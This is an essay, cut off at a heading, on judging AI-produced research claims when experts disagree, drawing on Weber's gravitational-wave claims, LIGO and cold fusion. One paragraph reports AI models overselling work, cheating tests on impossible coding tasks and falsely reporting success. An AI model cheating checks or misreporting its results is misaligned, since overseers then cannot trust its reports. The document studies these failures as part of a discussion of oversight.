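# Verifying AI-generated scientific claims when experts disagree on what counts as confirmation

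## What does it mean to confirm a claim, and why does grading AI research depend on it?

Confirmation in science is evidence that gives people good reason to accept a claim by some stated standard. Scientists do not all hold the same standard, so a result that satisfies one group of experts can leave another unpersuaded, sometimes for decades. Philosophers, historians and sociologists have long studied how such disputes arise and end. AI has given the subject practical importance, because AI systems now produce research claims faster than people can check them, and some person or body, the overseer, has to accept, reject or score each one.

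Suppose a hospital group gives an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a long task by itself, the records of a finished drug trial. For eighteen months, 300 patients with a slow nerve disease took the drug and 300 took a placebo. The agent reports that the drug slows the disease. Its evidence is that a protein in the blood rose 30% less in the patients on the drug. The protein is a biomarker, something doctors measure as a stand-in for what they cannot easily observe. About half the specialists in the disease accept it as a gauge of how fast nerve cells are dying. The other half reject it because they think the protein is debris, which the drug may only be helping the body to clear away. The trial was too short to show whether patients on the drug walk better or live longer.

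### Where the experts part ways

The specialists could be disagreeing about what the claim says, whether the method measures it, how strongly the evidence supports it, or how much evidence is enough.

"Slows the disease" might mean that the protein rises more slowly, that fewer nerve cells die, or that patients stay on their feet for longer. The trial comes close to settling the first claim but hardly begins to test the third. Ambiguous wording has contributed to real disputes. Scientists argued over the safety of the sweetener saccharin from soon after its discovery in 1878 until 2000. Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, reports that one manufacturing process left up to 31 impurities in the product and a different process left 23, and that many experimenters did not record which form they had tested or how it was made. Two toxicologists could therefore disagree about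 "saccharin" when they had fed their animals different substances.

In the drug case, the field is split over whether the method measures the thing claimed. Every measurement depends on some theory. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, two philosophers of science, argued that even a reading from a mercury thermometer depends on a theoretical concept of temperature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998). Nobody disputes thermometer readings, because everyone accepts the theory behind them. Everyone also accepts the laboratory's figure for the protein's concentration, but half the field rejects the theory used to infer from it that nerves are dying.

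People who agree on all of that can still weigh the same evidence differently. The historian of physics Peter Galison found this within the team that used the Gargamelle detector to look for weak neutral currents, a particle interaction nobody had yet observed. Some members put most weight on one photograph of a neutrino striking an electron. Others found the statistical evidence decisive, because the candidate events were distributed differently in space from the background of stray neutrons. Galison attributed the difference largely to training. Physicists who had worked with visual detectors tended to trust a single clear picture, while those who had worked with electronic counters tended to trust statistics. Similarly, a doctor who has seen one patient stop declining may disagree about the drug with a statistician who looks only at group averages.

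Confirming a claim also requires deciding how strong the evidence must be. In the 1960s, particle physicists hunted for new particles by plotting events on graphs and looking for bumps. They informally accepted a bump three standard deviations above the background, which chance alone produces at a given point on a graph 0.27% of the time. They later raised the threshold to four standard deviations, or 0.0064%, because they had noticed that they were plotting so many graphs each year that some three-deviation bumps were bound to be flukes. Across a thousand points, one should expect two or three. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which can try hundreds of analyses of one dataset in an afternoon.

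An overseer who hears only "not confirmed" cannot tell these disagreements apart, and they need different remedies. One specialist may say it because she wants a second trial, and another because no number of trials measuring this protein would convince him.

### What a failed test leaves open

Suppose the hospitals run a longer trial, and after five years the patients on the drug walk no better than the others. This result doesn't necessarily refute the claim that the drug works, because the prediction also assumed that the dose was high enough, that the patients took their tablets, that treatment began before the damage was irreversible, and that the walking test could detect a modest benefit. Any of these assumptions might be false instead.

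The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. If a hypothesis H and background assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ together imply an observation O, and O does not appear, it follows only that at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false. Duhem wrote that the experiment shows that there is an error, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us".

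Duhem took one example from optics, where Otto Wiener set out to refute F. E. Neumann's proposition about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Wiener reasoned that if Neumann was right, a pattern of light and dark bands should appear. None did, and he concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration, and Henri Poincaré showed that giving up this assumption would allow one to keep Neumann's proposition. Duhem thought a physicist with a failing theory is like a doctor who has to guess which organ is diseased from the state of the whole patient, unlike a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and inspect each wheel.

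When a prediction fails, past success is a poor guide to which assumption to drop. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. They found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also departed from the theory's predictions, they again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses these two cases to cast doubt on Duhem's remedy of trusting scientists' good sense. Similar problems arise in medicine. The United States banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969. By Vallverdú's account, the experiment behind the ban used a ten-to-one mixture of cyclamate and saccharin, the blend found in diet drinks. A bad result from the mixture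 could not by itself show which sweetener was responsible.

Duhem's problem shows that logic permits a scientist to blame any assumption, but the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that this does not make every choice equally reasonable. He was objecting to scholars who had concluded from the problem that scientists' interests and allegiances, more than the evidence, decide which beliefs survive. Scientists narrow the choice by testing assumptions separately. Before trusting a new spectrometer, for instance, they check that it reproduces the known lines of hydrogen. To test the protein that way, the specialists would need patients whose disease had slowed by some other measure that both camps accept. Without such a measure, they can't tell whether the protein tracks the disease until they know whether the disease has slowed, which is what the protein was supposed to show. The sociologist Harry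 Collins named this circle the experimenters' regress after watching physicists argue over gravitational waves.

### Mistakes and standards

Many scientific disagreements are simpler than this. If the agent had counted forty patients twice, both camps would call it an error and ask for the sum to be redone. In *Epistemology, Controversies, and Pragmatics*, the philosopher Marcelo Dascal calls this kind of exchange a "discussion", in which the parties come to acknowledge that a mistake caused the problem. In a "dispute", as Vallverdú summarises the scheme, the parties attribute their difference to attitudes or preferences, and no correction ends it. A "controversy" lies between the two, beginning with one problem and spreading to many.

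The dispute over the protein is partly about fact and partly about standards. A good enough experiment might show whether the protein tracks nerve death. Whether doctors should rely on a stand-in measure before that is known is a question of principle, and the answer depends on how much risk they will accept and what they think a trial is for. The philosopher Ernan McMullin sorted controversies into those of fact, theory and principle, and mixtures of these with politics or morals. He thought those of principle were the hardest to resolve. Resolving them is harder still because each camp tends to see the other as simply mistaken. A fair way to check whether the dispute comes from a mistake is to ask both camps what correction they would accept. If they name the same one, the cause is probably an ordinary error.

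AI systems make plenty of ordinary errors. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2026) criticizes them for overselling their work, playing down problems and claiming to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures for two models from earlier in 2026. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Developers could count these failures because everyone agrees on what finished code has to do. A careless analysis of the drug trial and a careful one that relies on the disputed protein might reach the same conclusion, and the overseer has to work out which one they have.

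### How a dispute closes

Closure is the point at which a scientific community stops treating a question as open, whether or not everyone agrees. *Scientific controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987) collects the work of a project in which more than thirty scholars studied how closure happens. In his chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, Beauchamp (1987) treats closure as the outcome of several possible processes and points out that a controversy can end without anyone having reached the truth. The table draws on the routes to closure distinguished by Beauchamp and others, as compiled by Vallverdú, and applies each to the drug.

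| Route to closure | What it would look like for the drug |
|---|---|
| Argument | Someone shows, from facts both camps already accept, that the protein cannot rise unless nerve cells die |
| New evidence | A five-year trial finds that treated patients keep walking for longer |
| Consensus | Most specialists decide that the results so far are good enough, though none is decisive |
| Procedure | The camps agree on a panel and its rules in advance, and the panel reports |
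| Negotiation | The camps settle on a form of words that both can live with |
| Loss of interest | A better drug appears and nobody studies this one any more |
| Decision by an authority | A regulator approves the drug on the strength of the protein alone |
| Redefinition | Specialists split the disease into two, and the protein turns out to track only one of them |

Argument and new evidence close a question by giving people reasons to believe the answer. A regulator's decision or a better drug can close it while leaving the claim about the protein as doubtful as before. Regulators may also follow another country's decision. Vallverdú notes that after the American ban on cyclamate, Sweden and Finland prepared within 72 hours to follow it without running their own tests, while Spain continued to allow the sale of cyclamate. Counting each national ban as a separate confirmation would have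 counted one decision several times.

Scientists may agree on a claim before the evidence supports it, which Chemistry World's *Science shouldn't be shy about controversies* describes as common. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Physicists held this belief without supporting evidence and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Closure is therefore some evidence that a claim is sound, but how much depends on how the field reached it. Closure is also slow. It took more than a century for saccharin, and an overseer grading an AI agent's report usually has to decide long before the field does.

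### A verdict as a score

Grading matters so much in AI because the grade affects the system as well as the claim. A judge, either a person or another AI system, reads a piece of work and scores it. Developers can use the score to train the system to produce more work like the work that scored well. An overseer can also use it to decide whether to accept the work, for example whether to publish a drug result or pay for the next trial. In both cases, the score is used as a proxy for whether the work is actually good.

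Grading works smoothly as long as the judge can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Most of these methods help the judge, often by breaking a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute point out that current methods assume a single person can judge each smaller question clearly and correctly. They doubt that this holds for much of research, where experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions.

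The drug report is easy to break into smaller questions. The overseer can rerun the code to check that the agent computed the averages correctly. The trial's records should show whether chance decided who got the drug. The laboratory can test samples of known concentration to check that it measured the protein accurately. The remaining question is whether less protein means fewer dying nerve cells, which is what the specialists were arguing about at the start. Breaking up the report isolates that question but doesn't make it any easier to answer. Bowkis and colleagues still think the approach is useful wherever the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true in AI safety research, the field that concerns them.

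Research tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A computer-checked proof is close to this end of the range, because a program verifies every step and people need only judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a study implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. Hardly anyone can define exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people recognise buses easily. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks cause more trouble because human judgement on them is also systematically flawed. Work that looks crisp often involves fuzzy choices. When an AI agent analyses a medical study, for example, its arithmetic is crisp, but it must first decide how to handle data from patients who dropped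 out.

The study's conclusion, that the drug slows the disease, is fuzzy and probably hard to supervise. Disagreement alone would not make it hard to supervise, since people can disagree and still be right more often than not. But if there is a fact about whether the protein tracks nerve death, then about half the specialists are wrong about it, and they will be wrong in the same direction every time an agent submits a study that relies on the protein. An overseer who picks one specialist as the judge will get consistent scores, but there is roughly an even chance that they will be consistently wrong. A system trained on those scores will also learn that judge's view of the protein.

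## How did physicists decide who had detected gravitational waves?

Physicists had a dispute of this kind in the early 1970s. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland reported that he had detected gravitational waves, which nobody had observed before. Other physicists then looked for them in six experiments and found nothing. Nobody could produce a gravitational wave of known strength to test a detector with, so each side could say that the other's detectors didn't work. By about 1975 nearly all physicists had decided that Weber was wrong.

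Harry Collins interviewed the physicists while they were still arguing. He concluded that the evidence alone did not force them to reject Weber's claim, and that social processes settled the matter. Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics who worked mostly from the published papers, concluded that the evidence was enough. If Franklin is right, an overseer can borrow physicists' methods for checking an untested instrument, but if Collins is right, those methods cannot settle the hardest cases, and a field's verdict may depend partly on who argued most forcefully.

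### Weber's bars

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that accelerating masses give off gravitational waves, much as accelerating electric charges give off light and radio waves. The waves are extremely hard to detect because gravity is so weak. Franklin and Collins note in a 2016 paper that the gravitational force between the electron and the proton in a hydrogen atom is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ times as strong as the electrical force.

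Weber's detector was an aluminium bar of about one and a half tons, hung from a wire in a vacuum. According to the National Academies, he expected a burst of waves to squeeze and stretch the bar by far less than the width of a nuclear particle and leave it ringing like a tuning fork. Crystals on the bar turned its vibrations into an electrical signal.

Heat alone makes such a bar vibrate, and some of these vibrations will cross any threshold set for an "event". Weber therefore used two bars, one in Maryland and one at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and looked for moments when both crossed the threshold together. To estimate how many coincidences would occur by chance, he shifted one bar's record in time relative to the other's and counted again. A real wave would reach both bars almost simultaneously, so it should produce extra coincidences when the records were not shifted.

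In 1969 Joseph Weber claimed to have found about seven events a day, according to *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's chapter on the case. That rate was about 1,000 times what calculations from general relativity allowed, Franklin writes in Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. Physicists took the claim seriously anyway. James Levine, who worked on one of the later experiments, recalled that he and others decided to try mainly because of a sidereal effect, meaning that the events seemed to follow the position of the stars overhead. Traffic and machinery follow the solar day, which is about four minutes longer than the sidereal day, so a pattern tied to the stars suggested a source in space.

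In March 1973, Physics Today described the attempts to reproduce Weber's results as "similar, but not identical". Bell Labs built a 3.6-tonne bar and changed the position of the sensors. Weber estimated that IBM's bar had a tenth of the mass of his smallest working detector, and he thought its designers had neglected temperature control. He found fault with all six experiments. His critics also found fault with each other's work, and only one of the six experiments escaped criticism from other physicists in the field.

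### Errors in the data

Some of the most damaging criticisms concerned Weber's handling of his own data, and they held no matter whose detector was better. Richard Garwin, who ran the IBM experiment with Levine, listed them in a December 1974 letter. Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged* contains the letter and Weber's reply.

David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found a mistake in the Maryland group's computer program. The program divided the data into records of 1,000 bins, each a tenth of a second long. If one bar crossed the threshold in the first or last bin of a record, the program paired that event with the next one from the other bar, however much later it came, and counted a coincidence. Garwin wrote that this error had created nearly all the "real" coincidences on one four-day tape. Weber's group corrected the program within a week. Weber replied that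 the corrected program still found eight events a day on the tape, and that two of the laboratories checking the tape had made larger errors than his. By his account, it took fourteen months for everyone to reach reasonable agreement about the tape.

Weber had also told colleagues that coincidences between a bar in Maryland and Douglass's bar in Rochester exceeded chance by 2.6 standard deviations. His group had assumed that the two laboratories used the same time zone, but one used Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time, so the "simultaneous" events were four hours apart. Weber answered that he had never published a positive claim from these data, and that the excess was larger than before after all corrections were made.

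A method that finds a signal between recordings made four hours apart may be able to find one in any data. Levine showed how this could happen by generating two streams of random numbers. He cut them into forty segments, tried three thresholds on each stream, and for every segment kept the combination that gave the most coincidences with no time shift between the streams. The result was an excess of 258 coincidences, about six standard deviations above chance. This did not prove that Weber had chosen his thresholds in the same way. But according to Garwin, Weber said at a conference that when his group found no excess, "we try harder". Weber said that Garwin had misreported him.

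Franklin and Collins recount a second-hand story in which Weber searched the same data with thousands of combinations of settings and defended this by saying he had done the same when hunting for radar signals in the war. Collins suggested that Weber's service on a submarine chaser might have influenced him, since a false alarm there wastes a few depth charges while a missed submarine can kill everyone on board. If the story is true, Weber took a standard of evidence that was reasonable in wartime and applied it to gravitational waves, where it produced false discoveries.

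### Two algorithms and a test pulse

The two sides also had different rules for picking events out of a bar's output. Most critics used a linear algorithm, which was better at catching the short pulses that physicists expected gravitational waves to produce. Weber preferred a nonlinear one. He admitted that for long periods his algorithm gave an excess of more than four standard deviations while the linear one gave essentially nothing. He argued that this happened because a bar keeps ringing after a single blow, so one wave could cross the threshold several times and produce several coincidences. Levine objected that a pulse of noise would also be counted several times, so the signal would stand out no better.

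The critics ran Weber's algorithm on their own data and still found nothing. They also calibrated their detectors by injecting pulses of known energy into the bars. They could detect these pulses with the linear algorithm but not with Weber's, and Weber could not detect such pulses with his own apparatus.

Weber concluded that real gravitational waves must come in longer pulses than his critics expected. This would explain why his algorithm found them and the other did not, but it also changed what he was claiming to have discovered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the critics searched for long pulses and found none. Weber also suggested that a weak wave might release energy already stored in the bar. Ronald Drever's group tested this in 1973 by injecting pulses too small to register, and none became detectable in two months.

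By 1975 physicists had reached a consensus against Weber, although he defended his results until he died in 2000. In 1976 he published figures showing an excess at many different thresholds, and in a 1977 paper he explained that he had stopped processing the data himself five years earlier to avoid bias. Nobody published an answer to these defences, which came after the consensus had formed. Franklin counted seven citations of the two papers by 1981, none of them very positive.

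### Collins's regress

The physicists arguing over Weber's bars faced the experimenters' regress, as did the specialists arguing over the protein. They needed a good detector to learn whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, but they couldn't tell whether a detector was good without already knowing whether there were waves for it to detect.

This circle doesn't arise for most instruments, because people agree in advance on what success looks like. Collins had also studied physicists building a new kind of laser. They had great trouble making it work, but they could easily tell when it did because a working one could vaporise concrete.

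In *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, Boyd describes an older case that lacked such a test. In the 1660s, Christiaan Huygens built an air pump modeled on Robert Boyle's. He found that if he first removed the dissolved air from a column of water, the water stayed up in its tube even after he pumped out the surrounding air. Huygens took this as a sign that his pump worked well, while Boyle took it as a sign that air remained inside. Robert Hooke then produced the same effect with an English pump, but Boyle still suspected leftover air. In 2015, Michael Nauenberg published a repetition with a modern pump, which showed that Boyle was about right. The water did fall, but only at a pressure that Nauenberg thinks the old pumps could not reach.

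In Weber's case, physicists told Collins that they judged each other's experiments partly by the experimenter's honesty and personality, the prestige of the university, previous failures and nationality. Collins inferred that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter. Feiten notes that this inference is weak, since people may rely on reputation even when better criteria exist.

Collins thought the decisive role belonged to a critic he called "Q", whom he later identified as Garwin. A member of Q's group told him that an ordinary paper reporting no signal "would have just sunk without trace". The group instead wrote a forceful one to end the matter. Franklin thought the attack mattered little, because negative results were accumulating before and after it. According to Kinzel in *Pluralism in Historiography*, the two disagree partly because of their sources. Collins focused on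 the critics' quarrels with each other, while Franklin stressed that they agreed about Weber, whatever they thought of particular arguments.

### Franklin's reply

Franklin argued that physicists have many ways to check an instrument without first knowing the answer they are using it to find. The table lists his strategies and two from the philosopher Ian Hacking, intervention and independent confirmation.

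| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Calibrate the instrument on a known phenomenon | A new spectrometer shows the known lines of hydrogen |
| Reproduce an artefact known to be present | A chemist puts a sample in oil and sees the oil's own spectrum as well |
| Rule out errors and other explanations | Scientists reporting electrical discharges in Saturn's rings exclude faulty telemetry, lightning and dust |
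| Argue from the pattern of the results | A poor telescope might show Galileo false spots of light, but hardly spots that orbit Jupiter by Kepler's third law |
| Explain the results with a well-supported theory | The W boson turns up with the mass that theory predicted |
| Use an instrument that works on well-supported principles | Biologists trust electron microscopes partly because they trust the physics behind them |
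| Use statistics | Particle physicists demand a bigger bump when they plot more graphs |
| Intervene and watch for the expected change | A biologist injects fluid into a cell and sees it change shape |
| Confirm the result independently | The same dots appear in a cell under several kinds of microscope |

Weber's critics had used several of these strategies. They had calibrated their bars, exchanged data and programs to check each other's results, and tested whether their choice of algorithm could explain their failure to find anything. Weber had failed the calibration, and the rate he reported conflicted with a well-supported theory. Franklin concluded that physicists made a reasoned judgement but did not follow a formula. There is no set number of errors that discredits an experiment. Boyd tries to rank the strategies. She counts calibration, sound statistics and ruling out plausible errors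 as necessary, independent confirmation as desirable, and known artefacts and intervention as optional.

Collins answered that calibrating an instrument assumes that the unknown signal will act on it in the same way as the test signal. Nobody would dispute this for a voltmeter checked against known voltages. Checking a bar detector with an electrical pulse assumes that a gravitational wave would act on the bar as the pulse does. One physicist disputed this, arguing that the pulse pushes on one end of the bar while a wave acts on all of it. He tried calibrating with the gravity of a small rotating bar instead. Collins thinks that Weber could have defended himself for longer by rejecting the electrical pulses. Weber could have rejected the rotating bar as well, because the pull of a nearby moving mass is not a gravitational wave.

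This shows that Weber could have held out without contradicting himself, but not that holding out would have been as reasonable as giving in. If he had rejected the test pulses, he would still have had to explain why his apparatus missed them, and he would have lost a way of showing that his own bars could detect anything. Rejecting them also wouldn't have helped with the programming error or the clocks, which were ordinary mistakes. Franklin therefore has the stronger case on whether physicists were right to reject the claim. Collins still has a point, because Franklin's strategies don't determine how much checking is enough, or what to do when someone denies that a test resembles the real thing.

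Collins and Franklin now disagree less than they did. Collins says that he never accused Weber's critics of being irrational. In their joint paper, he and Franklin accept that social factors play a part in how scientists come to accept results, and they differ mainly over historical method and what particular people intended. Collins adds there, as Boyd reports, that Franklin's criteria are necessary for establishing a new phenomenon but not sufficient "where dispute runs deep". Reputation can also be evidence. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) argues that physicists had reasons based on credibility for deciding whom to trust. An outsider facing divided experts also has to decide whom to trust on the basis of credibility.

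### The regress in numbers

An experiment may find nothing because the effect doesn't exist or because the apparatus can't detect it. Franklin (2004), in *Doing Much About Nothing*, calls this a real problem in the practice of physics. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how two people can interpret the same null result differently without either making a mistake.

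Suppose that a working detector misses a real signal 5% of the time. If there is no signal, or if the detector is broken, a null result has a probability of 95%. Let p be the probability that someone gives to Weber's claim beforehand, and w the probability that the detector works, and treat the two as independent. If the claim is true, the probability of a null result is

0.05w + 0.95(1 − w).

If the claim is false, it is 0.95. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the claim after a null result is

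p[0.05w + 0.95(1 − w)] ÷ {p[0.05w + 0.95(1 − w)] + 0.95(1 − p)}.

Suppose a believer starts 90% sure of the claim, a sceptic starts 10% sure, and both are 70% sure that the detector works. The expression in square brackets is then 0.32, so the believer's confidence in the claim falls to 0.288 ÷ (0.288 + 0.095), or about 75%. A similar calculation gives each person's new confidence that the detector works.

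| | Claim is true: before | Claim is true: after a null | Detector works: before | Detector works: after a null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 90% | 75% | 70% | 26% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 4% | 70% | 68% |
| Believer who accepts a calibration | 90% | 39% | 98% | 88% |
| Sceptic who accepts a calibration | 10% | 1% | 98% | 98% |

The believer and the sceptic start with the same opinion of the detector. After one null result, the believer thinks it is probably broken, while the sceptic still thinks it probably works. Each now judges the detector by whether it gave the result they expected, which is what Collins called the experimenter's regress.

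Calibration helps a great deal if both people accept it. Trust in the detector rises from 70% to 98% if it passes a test that a working detector is 21 times as likely to pass as a broken one. A null result then lowers the believer's confidence in the claim to 39%. But suppose she thinks a detector could respond perfectly to electrical pulses and still miss gravitational waves. She would expect such a detector to pass the test as easily as a working one, so her trust stays at 70% after the test, and the null result leaves her confidence in the claim at 75%.

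Weber faced six null results, and how strongly they count against his claim depends on whether the detectors could all have failed for the same reason. If any faults would be independent, six null results lower the believer's confidence from 90% to about 1%, even without calibration. If the detectors share one possible fault, so that either all of them work or none do, her confidence only falls to about 73%, hardly lower than after the first null result. Weber was in effect proposing a shared fault when he appealed to long pulses, because most of his critics relied on a linear algorithm suited to short ones. They tested this directly by running his algorithm on their own data, which gave him much more information than a seventh experiment with the linear algorithm would have.

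### LIGO's first detection

J. Anthony Tyson, who had run one of the unsuccessful searches, says in Lindley's *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves* that Weber's failure pushed researchers to try harder. LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, eventually succeeded. It has two L-shaped detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart, at Hanford in Washington and Livingston in Louisiana, and uses lasers to compare the lengths of their arms, which are kilometres long. On 14 September 2015 both detectors registered the same brief oscillation, 6.9 milliseconds apart. It matched the waves that general relativity predicts from two merging black holes.

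Like Weber, LIGO's scientists estimated how often chance would produce a coincidence by shifting one detector's record in time against the other's, but they did it millions of times. They had also written a procedure for claiming a first detection. A committee of fifteen people from LIGO and its European partner, Virgo, examined the evidence before publication, and *Report of the Detection Committee* (Whitcomb, 2016) gives their findings. Several separate searches had picked out the event. By one search's estimate, chance would produce something like it less than once in 200,000 years. Two searches used methods of estimating the false alarm rate that the groups had not fully reconciled, so the committee advised using the more cautious figures. Its members unanimously supported claiming a detection.

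In earlier runs, LIGO had used blind injections, fake signals that staff secretly added to test whether the analysts would find them. Staff could push on the detector's mirrors as a passing wave would, or add the wave's pattern to the data. This calibrates the people and the software along with the instrument. An overseer could similarly test an AI reviewer by slipping papers with known flaws into its workload. A push on a mirror is still not a gravitational wave, so the method still relies on Collins's assumption, though few physicists would dispute it in this form.

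Because LIGO could fake a signal, it also had to show that this one was not fake. No blind injection programme was running at the time. Investigators checked the channels through which someone could have inserted a signal and read the most critical control software line by line. They could not completely rule out that a program had altered the data and then erased itself. The committee called this "utterly implausible", partly because it would be so difficult and partly because it would take a conspiracy among "highly trusted colleagues". Physicists had given Collins similar reasons for trusting an experiment in the 1970s, but LIGO had to rely on trust only for what a long audit could not rule out.

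### The Copenhagen criticism

The estimate of chance coincidences assumes that noise in one detector is unrelated to noise in the other. Creswell, von Hausegger and colleagues (2017) questioned that assumption in *On the time lags of the LIGO signals*. They agreed that the signal stood out clearly. But when they subtracted the predicted wave from the data, the remaining data from the two detectors still matched best at a time shift of about seven milliseconds, the same shift as for the signal. Unrelated noise should not match better at that shift than at any other. They did not claim that correlated noise had produced the event, but they said LIGO had not yet clearly separated signal from noise.

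Two groups published reanalyses in 2018, both described in Quanta Magazine's *New Studies Rescue Gravitational-Wave Signal From the Noise*. Martin Green and John Moffat, who had no direct ties to LIGO, examined the Copenhagen group's method, which slid Hanford data along a fixed segment of Livingston data. When Green and Moffat slid Livingston data along fixed Hanford data instead, the correlation at seven milliseconds disappeared. They also inferred that the Copenhagen group had skipped a standard step that smooths the ends of a data segment to zero. Without this step, the abrupt ends can look like a pattern common to both detectors. When Green and Moffat added it, a second set of correlations disappeared too.

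The other reanalysis traced part of the trouble to a figure in LIGO's discovery paper. The figure showed a predicted wave and the noise left after subtracting it, but whoever prepared it had matched the wave to the data by eye. It was an illustration, and LIGO's claim did not depend on it. Nielsen, Nitz and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the noise residuals around the gravitational wave event GW150914*, repeated the Copenhagen test with this wave and with a properly fitted one. Chance would produce a correlation as strong as the one left over about once in 1,000 tries with the illustrative wave, and about 40% of the time with the fitted wave. Creswell and colleagues had apparently found traces of the gravitational wave that the rough subtraction had left behind.

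This dispute was easier to investigate than Weber's. LIGO had released its data, and Duncan Brown, one of Nielsen's co-authors and a former LIGO member, had gone to Copenhagen to examine the critics' code. The disagreement was over particular steps that anyone with the skills could repeat. Andrew Jackson, who led the Copenhagen group, still did not concede. He called Green and Moffat's paper "absolute rubbish", accused LIGO of misconduct over the figure, and said he was preparing a rebuttal. He still thought the signal might have come from lightning or an instrument fault. Most physicists had accepted the detection before the reanalyses. Frans Pretorius, a gravitational-wave expert at Princeton who took no part in them, said that he and most of the community had been satisfied for more than a year.

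By December 2018, LIGO and Virgo had recorded ten black-hole collisions and one collision of neutron stars, the very dense remnants of dead stars. By 2025, when the KAGRA detector in Japan was also taking part, the total had reached several hundred, according to Big Think. More black-hole collisions could not settle the dispute by themselves, because the Copenhagen group had reported similar correlations in two other events and Jackson doubted all of LIGO's signals. The neutron-star collision of 2017 provided a different kind of evidence. About 70 telescopes turned towards it and observed an explosion, which correlated noise at Hanford and Livingston could not have produced. The 2015 detection had no such check, because physicists do not expect merging black holes to give off observable light.

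## Why did cold fusion close without every expert agreeing?

Physicists were persuaded by the neutron-star collision of 2017 partly because telescopes and gravitational-wave detectors gave consistent evidence of it. In the dispute over cold fusion, measurements of heat and radiation conflicted. On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the Sun, in a jar on a laboratory bench. They had measured far more heat than they thought chemistry could explain, but only a tiny fraction of the radiation that so much fusion should produce.

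Within months, most scientists had stopped treating cold fusion as an open question. Nobody could produce the heat on demand, and the expected products of fusion were missing. Neither fact explained every report of heat, though, and some qualified scientists still accept those reports.

### Heat without neutrons

Fleischmann and Pons put a palladium electrode and a platinum one in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. An electric current split the water and drove deuterium into the palladium, which absorbs it readily. They thought the metal might pack the deuterium nuclei tightly enough for some to fuse.

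Fleischmann and Pons's main evidence was excess heat, meaning heat beyond what the current supplied. *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium* (Fleischmann and Pons, 1989) reported that palladium could give off more than 10 watts of excess heat per cubic centimetre for over 120 hours. That comes to about 4 million joules per cubic centimetre, or some 370 electronvolts for every palladium atom. A chemical reaction releases about one electronvolt, according to *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021). Fleischmann and Pons called it "inconceivable" that anything but a nuclear process was responsible. Someone who trusted the measurement could accept this argument without knowing what the process was.

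Nuclear physicists instead looked for the products of fusion. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they almost always produce either a neutron and helium-3 or a proton and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in roughly equal proportions. About once in ten million fusions, they produce helium-4 and a gamma ray. One watt of heat requires about a trillion fusions per second, and their radiation would be far easier to detect than their heat. Fleischmann and Pons estimated that one of their cells emitted 40,000 neutrons per second, but by their own calculation, the heat required a reaction rate millions to billions of times higher.

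They concluded that an unknown nuclear process was producing most of the heat, while most physicists thought something was wrong with the heat measurements. Both groups saw the same gap between heat and neutrons, but they trusted different parts of the evidence.

The physicists also had strong theoretical reasons for doubt. Deuterium nuclei in palladium stay at least 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice as far as in a molecule of deuterium gas. Even in the gas, fusion is so rare that a mass of deuterium equal to the Sun's would produce about one fusion a year. A new process would have to speed fusion up enormously, change its products, and turn the energy into heat without the usual radiation.

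Heat is also hard to measure in this kind of cell. The current splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, and in an open cell these gases escape, carrying off energy. In watts, they carry off 1.527 times the current in amps, so experimenters calculated

excess heat = measured heat + 1.527 × current − electrical power supplied.

A cell running on 1 amp at 4 volts receives 4 watts, of which the gases should carry off about 1.53, leaving 2.47 as heat. If a fifth of the gas recombines inside the cell, it gives back about 0.31 watts, which appears in the formula as excess heat equal to nearly 8% of the power supplied. Several groups reported excesses of 5% to 30%. Fleischmann and Pons reported that the amount of heavy water they needed to add matched what they would expect if the gases escaped. A closed cell avoids the problem by recombining all the gas on purpose. Most experimenters who used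 closed cells found no excess heat.

The paper also had ordinary faults. Fleischmann and Pons reported no heat measurements from control cells with ordinary water. They later published corrections that cut their most optimistic projection from 1,224% of break-even to 308%. They also reduced the scale of a gamma-ray graph, which was part of their evidence for neutrons, by a factor of 25.

### What the panels were asked

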